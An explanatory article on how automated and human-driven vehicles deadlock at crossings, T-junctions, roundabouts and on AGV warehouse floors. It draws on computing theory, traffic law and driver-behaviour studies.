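# Deadlock among automated vehicles at junctions and roundabouts

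## What is a deadlock among vehicles, and how does it differ from congestion?

A deadlock among vehicles is a state in which each vehicle in a group waits for another in the same group, so that none can move unless something outside the group changes. The term comes from computing, where two programs can block each other if one holds a disk, the other holds a file, and each needs both. Engineers now use it for cars at junctions and for automated guided vehicles (AGVs), the driverless carriers that follow fixed lanes in warehouses, factories and ports. A deadlock involves no crash and often no fault in any single vehicle. Human drivers also get into deadlocks, but they resolve them through a mix of traffic rules, social norms and gestures, as Aoki and Rajkumar observed in *A-DRIVE* (2022), whereas an automated vehicle can use only the methods its designers gave it.

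Four cars can deadlock where two streets cross, each with one lane each way and traffic keeping to the right. The cars arrive together, one from each side, all going straight on, and each stops in a different quarter of the square in the middle. The northbound car is in the south-east quarter and needs the north-east one, which the westbound car occupies. The westbound car needs the north-west quarter, which the southbound car occupies. The southbound car needs the south-west quarter, which the eastbound car occupies, and the eastbound car is blocked by the northbound car. All four braked in time to avoid a collision, but none can move forward.

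### The four conditions

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971), a survey of the problem in early operating systems, lists four conditions that must all hold for programs to deadlock. It also applies them to traffic, using the example of four cars at the corners of a square and treating the space under a car as the resource for which other cars compete.

The first condition is exclusive use, which always holds for cars because two of them never fit on one quarter of a crossing. Programs can sometimes avoid it, since any number of them may read the same file at once.

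The second is holding while waiting. A car always occupies some road, but its driver can choose where to wait. Many places forbid drivers to enter a junction unless there is room to leave it. Under that rule, the northbound car waits at the stop line, where it blocks no cross traffic, until it can take both of its quarters of the junction. Operating systems can prevent deadlock in the same way, by requiring a program to request all the resources it needs at once and not letting it start until it has them.

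Third, nobody takes a resource away from its holder. For cars this means that nothing removes a car from the crossing and no car backs up. If the streets behind were empty, one car reversing by one length would end the deadlock. The northbound car would back off the south-east quarter, the eastbound car would drive through it and away, and the southbound, westbound and northbound cars would follow in turn. But the streets behind are seldom empty, because four cars are likely to meet where a crossing is busy. Once a second car has pulled up behind the first, the first can reverse only if the second does, and so on to the end of the queue. Aoki and Rajkumar, who designed a protocol by which automated vehicles back out of deadlocks, treat reversing several vehicles as hard and slow enough that the car with more followers should normally stay put.

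The last condition is circular wait, a closed chain in which each car holds what the next one needs. If any one of the four cars were removed, the other three could drive off. Operating-system designers can rule out such chains by numbering the resources and making every program request them in ascending order. If the quarters of the crossing are numbered 1 to 4 anticlockwise from the south-east, the northbound car needs 1 and then 2, the westbound car 2 and then 3, and the southbound car 3 and then 4. The eastbound car needs 4 and then 1, which breaks the rule. No other numbering helps, because the four routes together form a loop. A circular wait is therefore always possible when cars claim the quarters one at a time in the order they drive over them.

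### The wait-for graph

A wait-for graph has one node for each vehicle and an arrow from each vehicle to the one it is waiting for. At the crossing, the northbound car has an arrow to the westbound car, the westbound to the southbound, the southbound to the eastbound, and the eastbound back to the northbound, so the four arrows form a cycle. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method for testing whether driving software deadlocks, defines a test run as containing a deadlock if at some moment the wait-for graph of its automated vehicles contains a cycle.

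If every vehicle has stopped and each is waiting for another, some of them must be waiting in a circle. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) shows this for a road network where a central program grants each vehicle the stretch of road it may use. Starting from any vehicle, one can trace the vehicle blocking it, then the vehicle blocking that one, and so on. Because the number of vehicles is finite, some vehicle must eventually appear twice, and the part of the chain between its two appearances is a closed circle. Bozga and Sifakis use this to bound how many vehicles a closed route can take. The starting vehicle need not belong to the circle. It may be the tenth car in a queue behind a car in the circle, in which case removing it would not end the deadlock.

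If every resource is one of a kind, a loop in such a graph is necessary and sufficient for deadlock, given the other three conditions. If some resources are interchangeable, a loop is necessary but not sufficient, as Coffman and colleagues point out. A quarter of a crossing is one of a kind, but a lane may not be. A car that could continue in either of two lanes, each blocked by a stopped vehicle, has two arrows. One may lie on a loop while the vehicle at the end of the other is about to drive away. A loop therefore proves deadlock only if each arrow means "cannot move until that one does".

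The graph also describes only a single moment, so two drivers who each hesitate for the other form a cycle even if it lasts only two seconds. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a car as waiting only after it has stood still for a set time, but no finite wait can prove that a car will never move. To prove that a deadlock is permanent, one must show either that the vehicles physically cannot move or that the rules they follow will never let them.

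### Congestion, starvation and breakdown

Most standing traffic is not deadlocked. In a queue at a red light, each car waits for the one ahead, and the first car waits for the light. When the light changes, that car goes and the rest follow. In *OpenRing*, a traffic-control method for AGV floors, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) distinguish congestion from deadlock by what happens later. Congestion drains once demand falls, whereas a closed ring of full lanes never does, so long as the vehicles keep their routes. A floor that empties after its entrances are shut was therefore congested rather than deadlocked.

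The amount of traffic is a poor guide to whether vehicles are deadlocked or merely congested. Lin and colleagues note that on a floor where each lane segment holds two vehicles, eight AGVs in the wrong places are enough to close the ring around one block, however few vehicles there are in total. Crowded roads, meanwhile, can be slow without being deadlocked. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) simulated cars on three road layouts, with a hundred runs on each and more cars than their proof of progress allows for. No run deadlocked, yet on the two city-block maps only 36% and 43% of the cars had reached their destinations when the runs stopped after 250 time steps. Some of the rest had set out late, since new cars kept appearing, and the share of cars that arrived would not by itself have shown whether any were deadlocked.

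Counting stationary vehicles can miss a deadlock that involves only some of the traffic. In their closed-loop simulations, Lin and colleagues called a run deadlocked when no vehicle moved for 60 seconds. This criterion would miss four vehicles blocking one another in one corner while others circulate, so they also checked each vehicle individually in the 114 runs of their own method and found none standing still at the end.

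In everyday use, "gridlock" covers both deadlock and congestion. Sam Schwartz, the New York traffic engineer who popularised the word, told Truck News in *Gridlock Sam* that he and his colleague Roy Cottam used to talk about Manhattan's street grid locking up, and that a reporter overheard the phrase during preparations for the 1980 transit strike. The New York Sun's *Transit Authority* describes the mechanism that the word strictly names. Cars that fail to clear a crossing block the cross traffic, which backs up along its own street and spreads the blockage. When the queues run all the way round a block and the head of each one needs space that the next one fills, the result is a deadlock extending over several junctions. But the word caught on at once and, according to Merriam-Webster's *How did 'gridlock' move so quickly?*, became the usual excuse for being late, so most of what people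 call gridlock is congestion. Even strict gridlock tends to clear among human drivers, because it depends on fixed routes, and a driver who gives up on a left turn and goes straight on, where there is room, breaks the cycle.

Starvation is a different failure that affects one vehicle at a time. A car on a side road gives way to a busy main road and never gets a gap, because each car it waits for drives on and is replaced by another. The arrow from the side-road car therefore always points to a moving car, and traffic as a whole may flow well. Starvation can be prevented with some form of fairness. In the protocol of Cai and colleagues, a car receives a token at every time step in which it makes no progress, and when cars compete over a lane change, the one with the most tokens goes first. Tokens would not help the four cars at the crossing, because even if the northbound car had waited longest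 and had the highest priority, there would still be a car on the north-east quarter.

A breakdown can look like a deadlock from the back of the queue. In a breakdown, the chain of waiting cars ends at one that waits for nobody and cannot move, and only towing that car solves the problem. In a deadlock, every car is in working order but they wait for each other in a circle, and removing any car in the circle solves the problem. A breakdown can also lead to a deadlock, because on one-way lanes a single late vehicle can cause the segments behind it to fill until the waiting vehicles form a circle.

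### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined both formally by treating a run of the system as an endless sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation could satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. They also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "everybody gets home without a crash" combines the safety property "no crash" with the liveness property "everybody gets home".

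A traffic recording can prove that safety failed if it captures a collision, but no recording, however long, can prove that a car will never arrive. To prove safety, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted move preserves. To prove liveness, meaning that every car eventually arrives, one also needs a quantity that cannot keep falling forever, such as the number of road segments the cars still have ahead of them, and an argument that it keeps falling until they have all arrived.

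A guarantee against collisions does not rule out deadlock. In the protocol of Cai and colleagues, a car may make a move only if it and every car it might affect could still stop afterwards without hitting anything. Every permitted move preserves this condition, so no two cars ever collide. The condition also holds if every car stands still, so the four cars at the crossing can satisfy it indefinitely. Cai and colleagues note that their safety theorem would remain true if the cars "simply stop for all time". They prove separately that all cars arrive, and that proof needs a limit on the number of cars on the road. Bozga and Sifakis find the same problem with traffic rules, since vehicles that always obey them can still end up in a blocked state.

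Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property and freedom from starvation as a liveness property. Deadlock qualifies as a "bad thing" that a safety property rules out because a circular wait closes at a definite moment and is final if nobody can reverse or reroute. Similarly, Lin and colleagues call a state of the floor safe when it contains no ring of full segments. Work on road vehicles mostly reserves "safety" for the absence of collisions and treats deadlock as a failure of liveness, since the vehicles involved never arrive. A claim that a traffic system is "provably safe" may therefore include freedom from deadlock, but for cars it more commonly means only that they will not collide.

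### Deadlock of space and deadlock of order

The four cars on their quarters are deadlocked over space. Each needs ground that another occupies, and their closed route has no free place. The ring of full lanes around a warehouse block is the same kind of deadlock on a larger scale. The smallest example involves two cars that enter a long single-lane road from opposite ends, too far apart for their sensors or radios to detect each other, and meet in the middle. Aoki and Rajkumar include this case among their examples. One of the cars has to back up to a passing place.

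In a deadlock of order, there is room to move, but each vehicle waits for another to go first. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with two automated cars at a junction, one going straight on and the other turning left across its path. The first detects the turn and stops to let the other through, while the other stops for the first. Small errors in position or clock time can also cause this kind of deadlock. If several cars reach a first-come, first-served junction almost together, each may compute that it arrived later than the others.

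A planned order of passage can also cause deadlock. Suppose a warehouse planner has decided that vehicle A must go before vehicle B at crossing 1, and B before A at crossing 2. If A reaches crossing 2 first and B reaches crossing 1 first, each waits for the other, even if every lane is half empty. Lin and colleagues proved that a strictly binding order can permanently stop traffic on a warehouse floor without any segment being full, so a controller that checks only for free space would not detect the deadlock. By contrast, they showed that when the order is not binding and the routes are fixed, any deadlock over storage space contains a ring of full segments.

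Deadlocks of order and deadlocks of space are worth distinguishing mainly because they need different remedies. A deadlock of order ends when one vehicle is allowed to go out of turn, either by drawing random numbers or by letting the planned order lapse after some seconds. This doesn't work for a deadlock of space, because the vehicle with permission to go has nowhere to go. Some vehicle must reverse, take another route or be removed. In a mixed deadlock, some vehicles are waiting for room and others for their turn, and it is enough to let one vehicle with room ahead go out of turn.

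A poorly designed fix for a deadlock in which vehicles are all giving way to each other can create one in which they physically block each other. For example, four cars may be waiting at the four stop lines of an empty crossing, each giving way to the others. If they all stopped at the same moment and are programmed to go after ten seconds without movement, they will enter together and stop with one car in each quarter of the crossing, each blocking another.

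## How can vehicles that all obey the right-of-way rules block one another?

Most right-of-way rules determine which of two vehicles goes first. If three or four vehicles arrive together, these priorities can form a cycle in which each vehicle must yield to the next. None of them may then enter the junction, even though it is empty and they have all obeyed the rules.

### Priority to the right

At a crossing without signs or lights, many countries give priority to the vehicle on the right. In Germany the rule is § 8(1) of the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), the road traffic regulations published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. Suppose the four cars of the earlier example, all going straight on, stop at the edge of the crossing instead of in the middle. The northbound car must wait for the westbound car on its right. For the same reason, the westbound car waits for the southbound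 one, the southbound for the eastbound, and the eastbound for the northbound. The wait-for graph is the same as when the cars stood on one another's road space, but the crossing is now free, so this is a deadlock of order.

At a T-junction, three cars are enough for a deadlock, because a driver who turns must also let oncoming vehicles through (§ 9(3) StVO). Suppose one car comes from the left and goes straight on, one comes from the right and turns left, and one comes up from the bottom of the T and also turns left. The car from the left must wait for the car from the bottom, which is on its right. The car from the bottom must wait for the car from the right for the same reason. The car from the right has no road on its right, but it must wait for the car from the left because it is turning across that car's path. *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations* (Strelau and Deml, 2026)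 describes this case for Germany, Austria and the Netherlands. The deadlock depends on where each car is heading. If the car from the bottom turned right, it would no longer cross the path of the car from the right and could go first.

### Why a total order cannot run in a circle

A strict total order ranks all the vehicles in a single sequence. Of any two, one is ahead of the other, and if A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, then A is ahead of C. Priority to the right fails this last condition. The northbound car must yield to the westbound car, and the westbound car to the southbound car, but the rule does not require the northbound car to yield to the southbound one.

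A total order of the vehicles rules out circular waiting. Each vehicle *v* has a number *r(v)*, its place in the line, and waits only for vehicles with smaller numbers. Suppose that *v₁* waits for *v₂*, *v₂* for *v₃*, and so on up to *vₙ*, which waits for *v₁*. Then *r(v₁)* > *r(v₂)* > … > *r(vₙ)* > *r(v₁)*, which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Since the number of vehicles is finite, one of them has the smallest number. It waits for no other vehicle, so it can go if there is room ahead of it, and then the next one can.

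The proof requires only that the ranking has no cycles. The ranking must also be total, because two vehicles whose paths cross may both wait or both go if neither is ranked above the other.

Bozga and Sifakis formalise an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, with three rules. A vehicle stays at its sign while another is crossing. If two vehicles are waiting, the one that has waited less stays put. If they have waited equally long, the one at the lower-ranked entry stays put. Four cars that stop at the same instant therefore leave in order of entry rank. Any fixed ranking would prevent deadlock, but if rank took priority over waiting time, a steady stream from the top-ranked entry could keep the others waiting indefinitely. With waiting time first, a car at the head of a single-lane approach yields to at most one car from each of the other approaches, because the next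 car there reaches the stop line later.

Bozga and Sifakis assume only a partial order among the entries of a junction, and a total order where lanes merge. If two cars have waited equally long at entries that are not ranked against each other, none of the rules as printed requires either car to wait, so both may enter. The rules work as intended only if the ranking covers every pair of entries whose paths cross.

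All the vehicles must also use the same order. A central program does this by timing every wait with one clock. If each car estimates the arrival times itself, the cars may follow different total orders, which can combine to form a circle of cars waiting for one another even if each order is valid on its own. Automated junctions that compute priorities or hand out reservations avoid this by deciding the order in one place or by an agreed method.

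### What the law provides

Under section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code, as reproduced by the legal website Pocket Law, a driver gives way to any vehicle that has already entered the intersection, whereas the common summary of the American all-way stop is that whoever stops first goes first. If two vehicles enter together from different roads and every approach has a stop sign, the one on the left gives way to the one on its right. Four cars that stop together can therefore each have to wait for the car on their right. The ordinary stop-sign rule, under which a driver who has stopped gives way to traffic on the other road, doesn't resolve this, because Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21802* exempts junctions with stop signs on all approaches. The all-way stop rule can thus fail as worded, and Bozga and Sifakis add the ranking by waiting time and the fixed ranking of entries to it.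 The *California Driver's Handbook* also instructs drivers to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, so a power cut can bring the problem to junctions that normally have signals.

California's rules avoid the three-car circle at T-junctions without signs. A vehicle on the road that ends gives way to vehicles on the road that continues, and section 21800 does not apply priority to the right between oncoming vehicles when one is turning left. The car from the left therefore goes first, the car from the right turns left after it, and the car from the road that ends goes last. But the all-way-stop clause has no exception for the road that ends, so three cars at a T-junction with three stop signs can still block one another.

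German law keeps this circular priority but provides a way out. Under § 11(3) of the StVO, a driver who has priority "muss darauf verzichten, wenn die Verkehrslage es erfordert" (must forgo it if the traffic situation requires). The same sentence allows a driver to rely on someone else's waiver only after reaching an understanding with that person. The provision does not specify who should give way. In a symmetrical deadlock, the duty falls on all four drivers alike, so they remain blocked if they all wave one another on.

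The StVO also makes the situation harder to read, because § 8(2) requires a driver who has to wait to show it in good time, particularly by keeping to a moderate speed. Everyone in the circle has to wait, so each driver slows down and sees the car on the right slowing too, which looks like an offer to let them through. But § 11(3) forbids drivers to rely on such an offer unless they have reached an understanding with the other driver, and the text does not define what counts as one.

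To break the deadlock, a driver must also waive priority to the car that is waiting for them. At the four-way crossing, the westbound driver can let the northbound car go, since it was waiting only for the westbound one. The eastbound car can then go, followed by the southbound car and finally the westbound one. Waving on the southbound car instead changes nothing, because that car already had priority over the westbound one and is still waiting for the eastbound car.

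Under the Austrian rule, as reproduced in the legal database JUSLINE, a vehicle that stops for any reason waives its priority. Other drivers may rely on a waiver only if they can recognise it beyond doubt. Once all four cars have stopped, none of them has priority. The cars are no longer in a circle where each must yield to the next, but the rule doesn't set an order for them to go in. It does favour a car that is still rolling when the others have stopped.

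Laws on keeping junctions clear deal with deadlock over space. Under § 11(1) of Germany's StVO, when traffic backs up, a driver may not enter a crossing on which they would have to wait, even with priority or a green light. In California, under *Vehicle Code section 22526* (Public.Law), a driver may not enter an intersection, even on a green light, unless there is enough space on the other side for the vehicle to stand without obstructing traffic from either side. The Anti-Gridlock Act of 1987 introduced this rule, which took effect in January 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anti-Gridlock Law Makes Illegal What Used to Be Just Impolite*. A breach counts as a stopping or parking violation, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 912* (2016). Delaware has a similar rule, and Britain marks its "box junctions" with yellow cross-hatching.

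These rules don't help when four cars are waiting at the edge of an empty crossing, because all four are already obeying them. Drivers also check for space separately under these rules, so a car going straight on and a car turning into the same street can both see the only free space beyond the junction and enter. One of them then has to stop on the crossing. To prevent this, somebody has to reserve the space for one car before the other sets off.

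### Junction rules written as logic

Automated vehicles need these rules in a form that a program can check, and the rules for junctions have been among the harder ones to formalise. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formalised set of traffic rules in the literature. One earlier study it reviews covered the rules for highway driving in detail but did not concretely formalise right of way. Another wrote the rules as contracts between vehicles but left out right of way and the zipper merge, which are difficult to formalise because it is uncertain what the other driver will do.

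*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) found only one work among those it compared that had formalised junction rules, and none that covered spatial questions such as whether there is room to enter. It also describes a first-order logic formalisation whose designers tested it at three-way and four-way uncontrolled intersections in CARLA, a driving simulator. Bozga and Sifakis cite work of this kind as showing that a simulator can use formal rules to control such intersections safely. Safe control here means avoiding collisions, which does not guarantee that four vehicles arriving at the same time will ever move.

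The rules that Bozga and Sifakis wrote show why a formal rulebook can cover collisions completely without ensuring progress. Under every rule, if a certain situation holds now, one vehicle's speed must not exceed some limit at the next step. The limit may be the speed from which the car can still brake before a stop sign, the speed limit of the road, or zero, so a car that stands still meets every rule. Bozga and Sifakis deliberately left out the logical operators "eventually" and "until", which could express that a waiting car must at some point go. They add a separate condition for progress.

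Legal codes have a similar bias. The StVO comes closest to requiring drivers to move in § 3(2), which forbids driving so slowly without good reason that it obstructs traffic, but having to yield to another road user is a good reason.

The exact wording of a rule matters too. Read literally, Bozga and Sifakis's rule that a car must stay at its stop sign while another crosses applies only when the other car's speed is above zero. It therefore does not cover a car that has stopped inside the junction, although their later argument about blocked traffic assumes that vehicles do wait for such a car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which formally defines who is to blame for a collision, covers this case explicitly. When a car has run into trouble in the middle of a junction and its light is red, the car with the green light must still brake if it has the distance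 to do so, on the principle that "right of way is given, not taken".

Like the first half of § 11(3), that principle sometimes requires a driver with priority to give it up. It prevents a crash with the stranded car, but it would fail for the four cars at the empty crossing, because if each one waits to be given the right of way, none of them will go.

### What drivers do: the Karlsruhe studies

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have spent about a decade studying how human drivers get out of these situations. *Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations* (Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues, 2024) summarises most of this work. It covers the T-junction with three cars and the "equal narrow passage", where two oncoming cars meet at a gap wide enough for one and neither has priority.

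Trained observers first watched one T-junction and one narrow passage in Karlsruhe for five hours each and recorded 33 events at the junction and 40 at the passage. Drivers communicated mainly through the way they drove. At the T-junction, the observers noted 71 signals of that kind, such as braking or holding speed, and 32 explicit ones, mostly indicators. At the narrow passage, drivers who arrived second but went through first had mostly kept their speed or accelerated. Strelau and Deml cite an observation of the same length in which 9% of the interactions at an intersection were deadlocks. If that figure refers to the same 33 events, there were about three deadlocks.

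Drivers then went to a traffic training area, where examiners in the other cars followed scripts. Each participant drove through twelve times, meeting each of six scripts twice. At the narrow passage, the scripts had the intended effect on the 22 participants. When the examiner stopped or braked and flashed the headlights, participants went first in 75% to 83% of runs. When the examiner held speed, accelerated or kept rolling at 15 km/h, they went first in 9% to 35%. Participants felt safest when they went first.

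The results at the T-junction, with 20 participants, were less clear-cut. Both examiners stopped in two of the scripts, which differed only in that an examiner also flashed the headlights in one. Participants went first in 58% of runs with the flash and in 5% without it. So when three cars are involved, stopping alone does not seem to persuade the others to go. Participants felt more confident here going second or third. They gave explicit signals in only 42 of 240 runs, and half of those signals were the useless wave described above, made to the driver on their right, who already had priority over them. Nearly all the participants in both experiments were men, with an average age of about 23 or 24, so the percentages may not apply to drivers in general.

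Misdirected waves suggested that people had not understood the situation, and Strelau and Deml tested this. They showed 146 people videos of a car approaching a T-junction from each of its three arms, seen from the driver's seat, and analysed the answers of 140. In nine of the videos, the other two cars arrived at the same time and the three cars formed a deadlock. All three braked, and each video stopped a second before they came to rest. All participants estimated how likely they were to drive first, and separate groups answered further questions.

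The 33 people asked who had the right of way recognised the deadlock, answering correctly that nobody did, in only 6% of cases. With a static diagram that people could study for as long as they liked, the figure across all participants was still only 16%. Poor observation explains part of the failure, since a group asked where the other cars were heading got at least one car wrong in 23% of cases. But in the other 77% of cases people had the information they needed, and Strelau and Deml conclude that most drivers apply only one of the two rules involved, usually priority to the right. When shown the diagram, about half picked the car from the right and a quarter the car from the left.

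A shared mistake could resolve the deadlock. If everyone wrongly believed that the car from the right had priority, it would go first, followed by the car from the bottom and then the car from the left. But people's answers changed with their own position. Only 32% of those approaching from the right thought they had priority, as did 6% from the left and 2% from the bottom. If one treats these shares as independent chances, no driver would believe it was their turn in about 63% of such meetings, and the drivers from the left and the right would both believe it was theirs in about 2%. This is a rough calculation from a small group, but it fits what participants reported about their own behaviour. On average, they put their chance of driving first at 21%. Their estimates were highest when they came from the right and lowest from the bottom, where earlier video studies with 30 and 34 people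 had also found the lowest values. Recognising the deadlock made no significant difference to these estimates.

Advice for automated vehicles has changed with new evidence. An early recommendation was that they should generally try to go first at T-junctions, because people prefer to follow. At narrow passages, Strelau and colleagues instead advise the automated car to yield to the human driver by stopping clearly or flashing its headlights. At T-junctions, they suggest that it hold its speed to show that it is going first, unless the human driver is following another vehicle through the junction. In that case it should stop and let the human driver pass, because people tend to follow the car in front.

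Strelau and Deml now recommend that the automated car go first when it comes from the right, slowing down without stopping, because others most often expect that car to move. Cars from the left or the bottom are less suitable. Strelau and Deml also warn against relying on flashed headlights, since drivers react mainly to the car opposite them, which may not be the one that can give them priority. This warning seems to conflict with the large effect flashing had at the training area, where the examiners were following a script.

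The evidence for these recommendations comes from intentions that people stated without facing any risk of a crash, and from videos in which every car braked in the same way. Nobody has tested the recommendations on passengers of automated cars. They also raise a legal difficulty, because an automated car that rolls forward from the right relies on the driver from the left to give up priority. Under § 11(3), it may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with that driver, who in most cases does not know that there is any priority to give up.

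## Why can a roundabout lock up when entering traffic gives way?

A roundabout can lock even if every driver gives way correctly, because the give-way rule only controls how cars enter the ring, the circular roadway around the central island. When an exit is full, a car that wants to leave there has to stay on the ring, and the queue behind it can hold up the same traffic that is filling the exit. The rule does prevent another kind of lock-up, which was common on older circles and led Britain to adopt it.

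### Entering cars have priority

Traffic circles reached the United States in 1905 with Columbus Circle in New York. On the large circles that followed, entering vehicles had priority so they could join at speed, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's design guide *Roundabouts* (2000). American engineers turned against the design after the mid-1950s because of crashes and congestion, and in many other countries circles locked up as traffic grew.

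A small model shows how a roundabout can lock up when entering traffic gives way. The ring has eight places, each long enough for one car, numbered 1 to 8 in the direction of travel, with 1 following 8. Four roads, A to D, meet the ring. Cars leave it from the odd places (1 for road A, 3 for B, 5 for C, 7 for D) and join it at the even ones (2 from A, 4 from B, 6 from C, 8 from D). Every car goes straight across, so a car from A joins at 2 and leaves from 5 onto road C.

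Four cars enter at the same time, one from each road, and move forward one place, to 3, 5, 7 and 1. If entering cars have priority, the next four then take 2, 4, 6 and 8, which fills the ring. The car on 5 came from B and has to leave from 7, the car on 7 has to leave from 1, and none of the other six is at its exit either. Each car is blocked by the one ahead, so none can reach its exit even though all four exit roads are empty.

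For decades, Britain had no priority rule at roundabouts. A road enthusiast's history, also called *Roundabouts*, describes joining traffic squeezing in wherever it could while circulating traffic tried to make way. In October 1958 the Road Research Laboratory, a government body, put up signs on the approaches to one roundabout in Middlesbrough telling drivers to give way to traffic from their right, which is where circulating cars come from in Britain. Much of the peak-hour congestion disappeared, although drivers on some approaches still waited up to a minute. This evidence comes from a single site, and the account gives no before-and-after counts, but the Ministry of Transport soon received many requests to use the signs. According to FHWA, the United Kingdom made the rule mandatory at all circular intersections in 1966.

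Read literally, the Middlesbrough signs can cause deadlock even when the roundabout is empty. If a driver is waiting at each of the four entries, each has another driver on their right, so all four must wait, as they would under priority to the right at an unmarked crossing. FHWA's version avoids this by telling entering drivers to yield to circulating traffic, which doesn't include cars waiting at the other entries.

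### Circulating cars have priority and every exit is clear

In the model, giving way means that a car may join at an even place only if that place and the odd place before it are both empty, so a joining car never gets in the way of one already on the ring.

Under this rule, at least one place in the ring is always empty. A car that joins at place 4 leaves place 3 empty, and no road feeds place 3 directly. If several cars join at once, each leaves its own empty place. Cars that then move round the ring shift the empty places without reducing their number, and each car that exits adds another.

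It follows that every car on the ring gets out. Any given car has a nearest empty place somewhere ahead of it. The car just behind that place has priority over anyone waiting to join, so it moves up, which brings the empty place one step closer to the given car. If the car just behind is at its exit, it leaves instead, with the same effect. This repeats until the place directly in front of the given car is empty, and then that car moves. No car has more than seven places to travel, so each leaves after a finite number of moves, however many others are queuing to get in, and the ring empties once cars stop joining.

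The argument holds only if the ring has room for cars between one entry and the next. If it has room for only four cars, one in front of each entry, four drivers who enter at the same moment fill it. If all four are going straight on, each is blocked by the car ahead, like the four cars on the four quarters of a crossing.

The give-way rule also does not guarantee that waiting drivers will be able to enter. FHWA describes how one dominant movement makes the circulating traffic so dense that drivers at the next entry find no gap, which is starvation rather than deadlock.

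### Circulating cars have priority and an exit is full

Suppose roads A and B are the two ends of a one-way street that runs round a block and past a school. Cars going to the school leave the ring from place 3 and rejoin it at place 2. The street has four places, numbered 9 to 12 in the direction of travel.

1. Four parents stand in the street, on places 9 to 12. The one at the front, on 12, is waiting for a child to get out. The ring is empty.
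2. A car from road C joins at 6, bound for the school, and drives round to place 3. Place 9 is full, so it stops there.
3. A second car does the same and stops behind the first, on place 2.
4. The child gets out, and the driver on 12 wants to rejoin the ring and leave by road C, whose exit is clear. Place 2 is full.

The cars on places 12, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 are now each waiting for the next car in that order, and the car on 11 is waiting for the car on 12. These six cars fill a closed route of six places, so none of them can move, even though places 1 and 4 to 8 are empty. Nobody has broken the give-way rule, and reversing the priorities now would change nothing, because the place that the returning car needs is already taken.

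The lock is permanent only because the queue beyond the exit must pass through the ring to drain. If the street had ended at a red light instead of leading back to the ring, this would have been ordinary congestion, though it would also have delayed drivers with clear exits who were behind the car on place 3.

Two neighbouring roundabouts joined by one road can produce the same chain without any street round a block. Cars on the western roundabout are waiting to enter the eastbound lane, which is full. Their queue extends back round the ring and blocks the first car in the westbound lane from entering. Cars on the eastern roundabout are waiting to enter the westbound lane, which is also full, and their queue blocks the first car in the eastbound lane in the same way.

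FHWA asks designers of closely spaced roundabouts to calculate the 95th-percentile queue on each approach (the length exceeded only 5% of the time) and to leave room for it. It warns that where there is too little room, drivers will sometimes queue back into the upstream roundabout "and may cause it to lock". FHWA also writes in the guide's introduction that the 1966 rule prevented circular intersections from locking up, which is true when the exits stay clear.

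One layout removes the chain between the two rings. Where a roundabout stands on each side of a motorway, engineers can give both a raindrop-shaped central island, closed at the end facing the other roundabout, so that drivers arriving along the connecting road do not have to yield. FHWA notes that one can analyse the pair as a single large roundabout pinched in the middle. The connecting road is in effect part of the ring, so the argument for clear exits applies to the whole ring, and the pair can lock only if a road leading out of it fills up.

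### The AGV hall with a roundabout

Lin and colleagues tested the usual roundabout rule on automated guided vehicles. Under this rule, circulating vehicles go first, and a vehicle whose exit is full waits on the ring. One of their simulated floors is a hall with a four-by-four layout that opens onto a roundabout of 10 m radius with three two-lane arms. The vehicles are 1.43 m long, and each stretch of lane between crossings holds two.

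The hall ran at a load of 0.8, meaning that vehicles arrived at 80% of the limit that a formula gives for the busiest crossing. Each of three random seeds gave a different stream of arrivals and was run both without disturbance and under heavy disturbance. In the disturbed runs, 40% of the vehicles stopped once in an aisle for five to ten seconds, and information about the floor reached the coordinator half a second late.

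Every run under the roundabout rule deadlocked, including those in which nothing else went wrong. According to Lin and colleagues, the cause was the same as in the school example: vehicles that could not leave stayed on the ring until full segments formed a closed loop through the roundabout and the hall. The rule also led to deadlock in the hall in a physics simulator that models the vehicles' real dynamics. Their own method, OpenRing, blocks any move that would fill the last place on such a loop, and it kept the hall operating in every run.

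Circulating priority was no worse in the hall than the alternatives. Serving vehicles in order of arrival also deadlocked in every run there, and so did a planner that recomputed routes and passing orders every two seconds. The runs show that circulating priority gave no protection against deadlock. They are less informative about when deadlock starts, because Lin and colleagues tried only one heavy load in the hall. On their plain grids, traffic was already saturated at 0.6.

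Roundabouts themselves were not the cause either. Another floor consisted of nine touching roundabouts of 8 m radius, turning in alternate directions. Vehicles served in order of arrival never deadlocked on it, even at twice the hall's nominal load.

### How far this carries over to public roads

Lanes between junctions on public roads usually hold far more than two vehicles, so a queue takes longer to reach back to where it started. On a two-lane ring, continuing traffic can also pass a car waiting for its exit. The larger difference is what drivers do once they are stuck.

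A driver on a roundabout can easily give up on an exit. In the school example, the driver on place 3 can carry on to place 4 and either take another road or go round again. The car behind then moves up to 3, which frees place 2 and lets the parent on 12 come out. But if a third car bound for the school is on place 1, it has priority for place 2, and once it moves there the route is full again until another driver gives up. The planner that deadlocked on the AGV hall could also change routes, but it did not check whether a move would close a ring. Drivers do not check either, and they see less of the queue than the planner did.

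Drivers also leave gaps. If the second car had stopped on place 1 and let the parent on 12 go in front, that one free place would have been enough to keep traffic moving. The parent moves to 2, the three cars behind in the street each move up, the car on 3 leaves for the school, and the parent drives off the ring at road C. Both drivers have to cooperate, because under strict priority the parent may not join while a car stands on place 1. If one automated car were programmed to leave a gap and the other never to enter in front of circulating traffic, both would stay stopped even though there was room to move.

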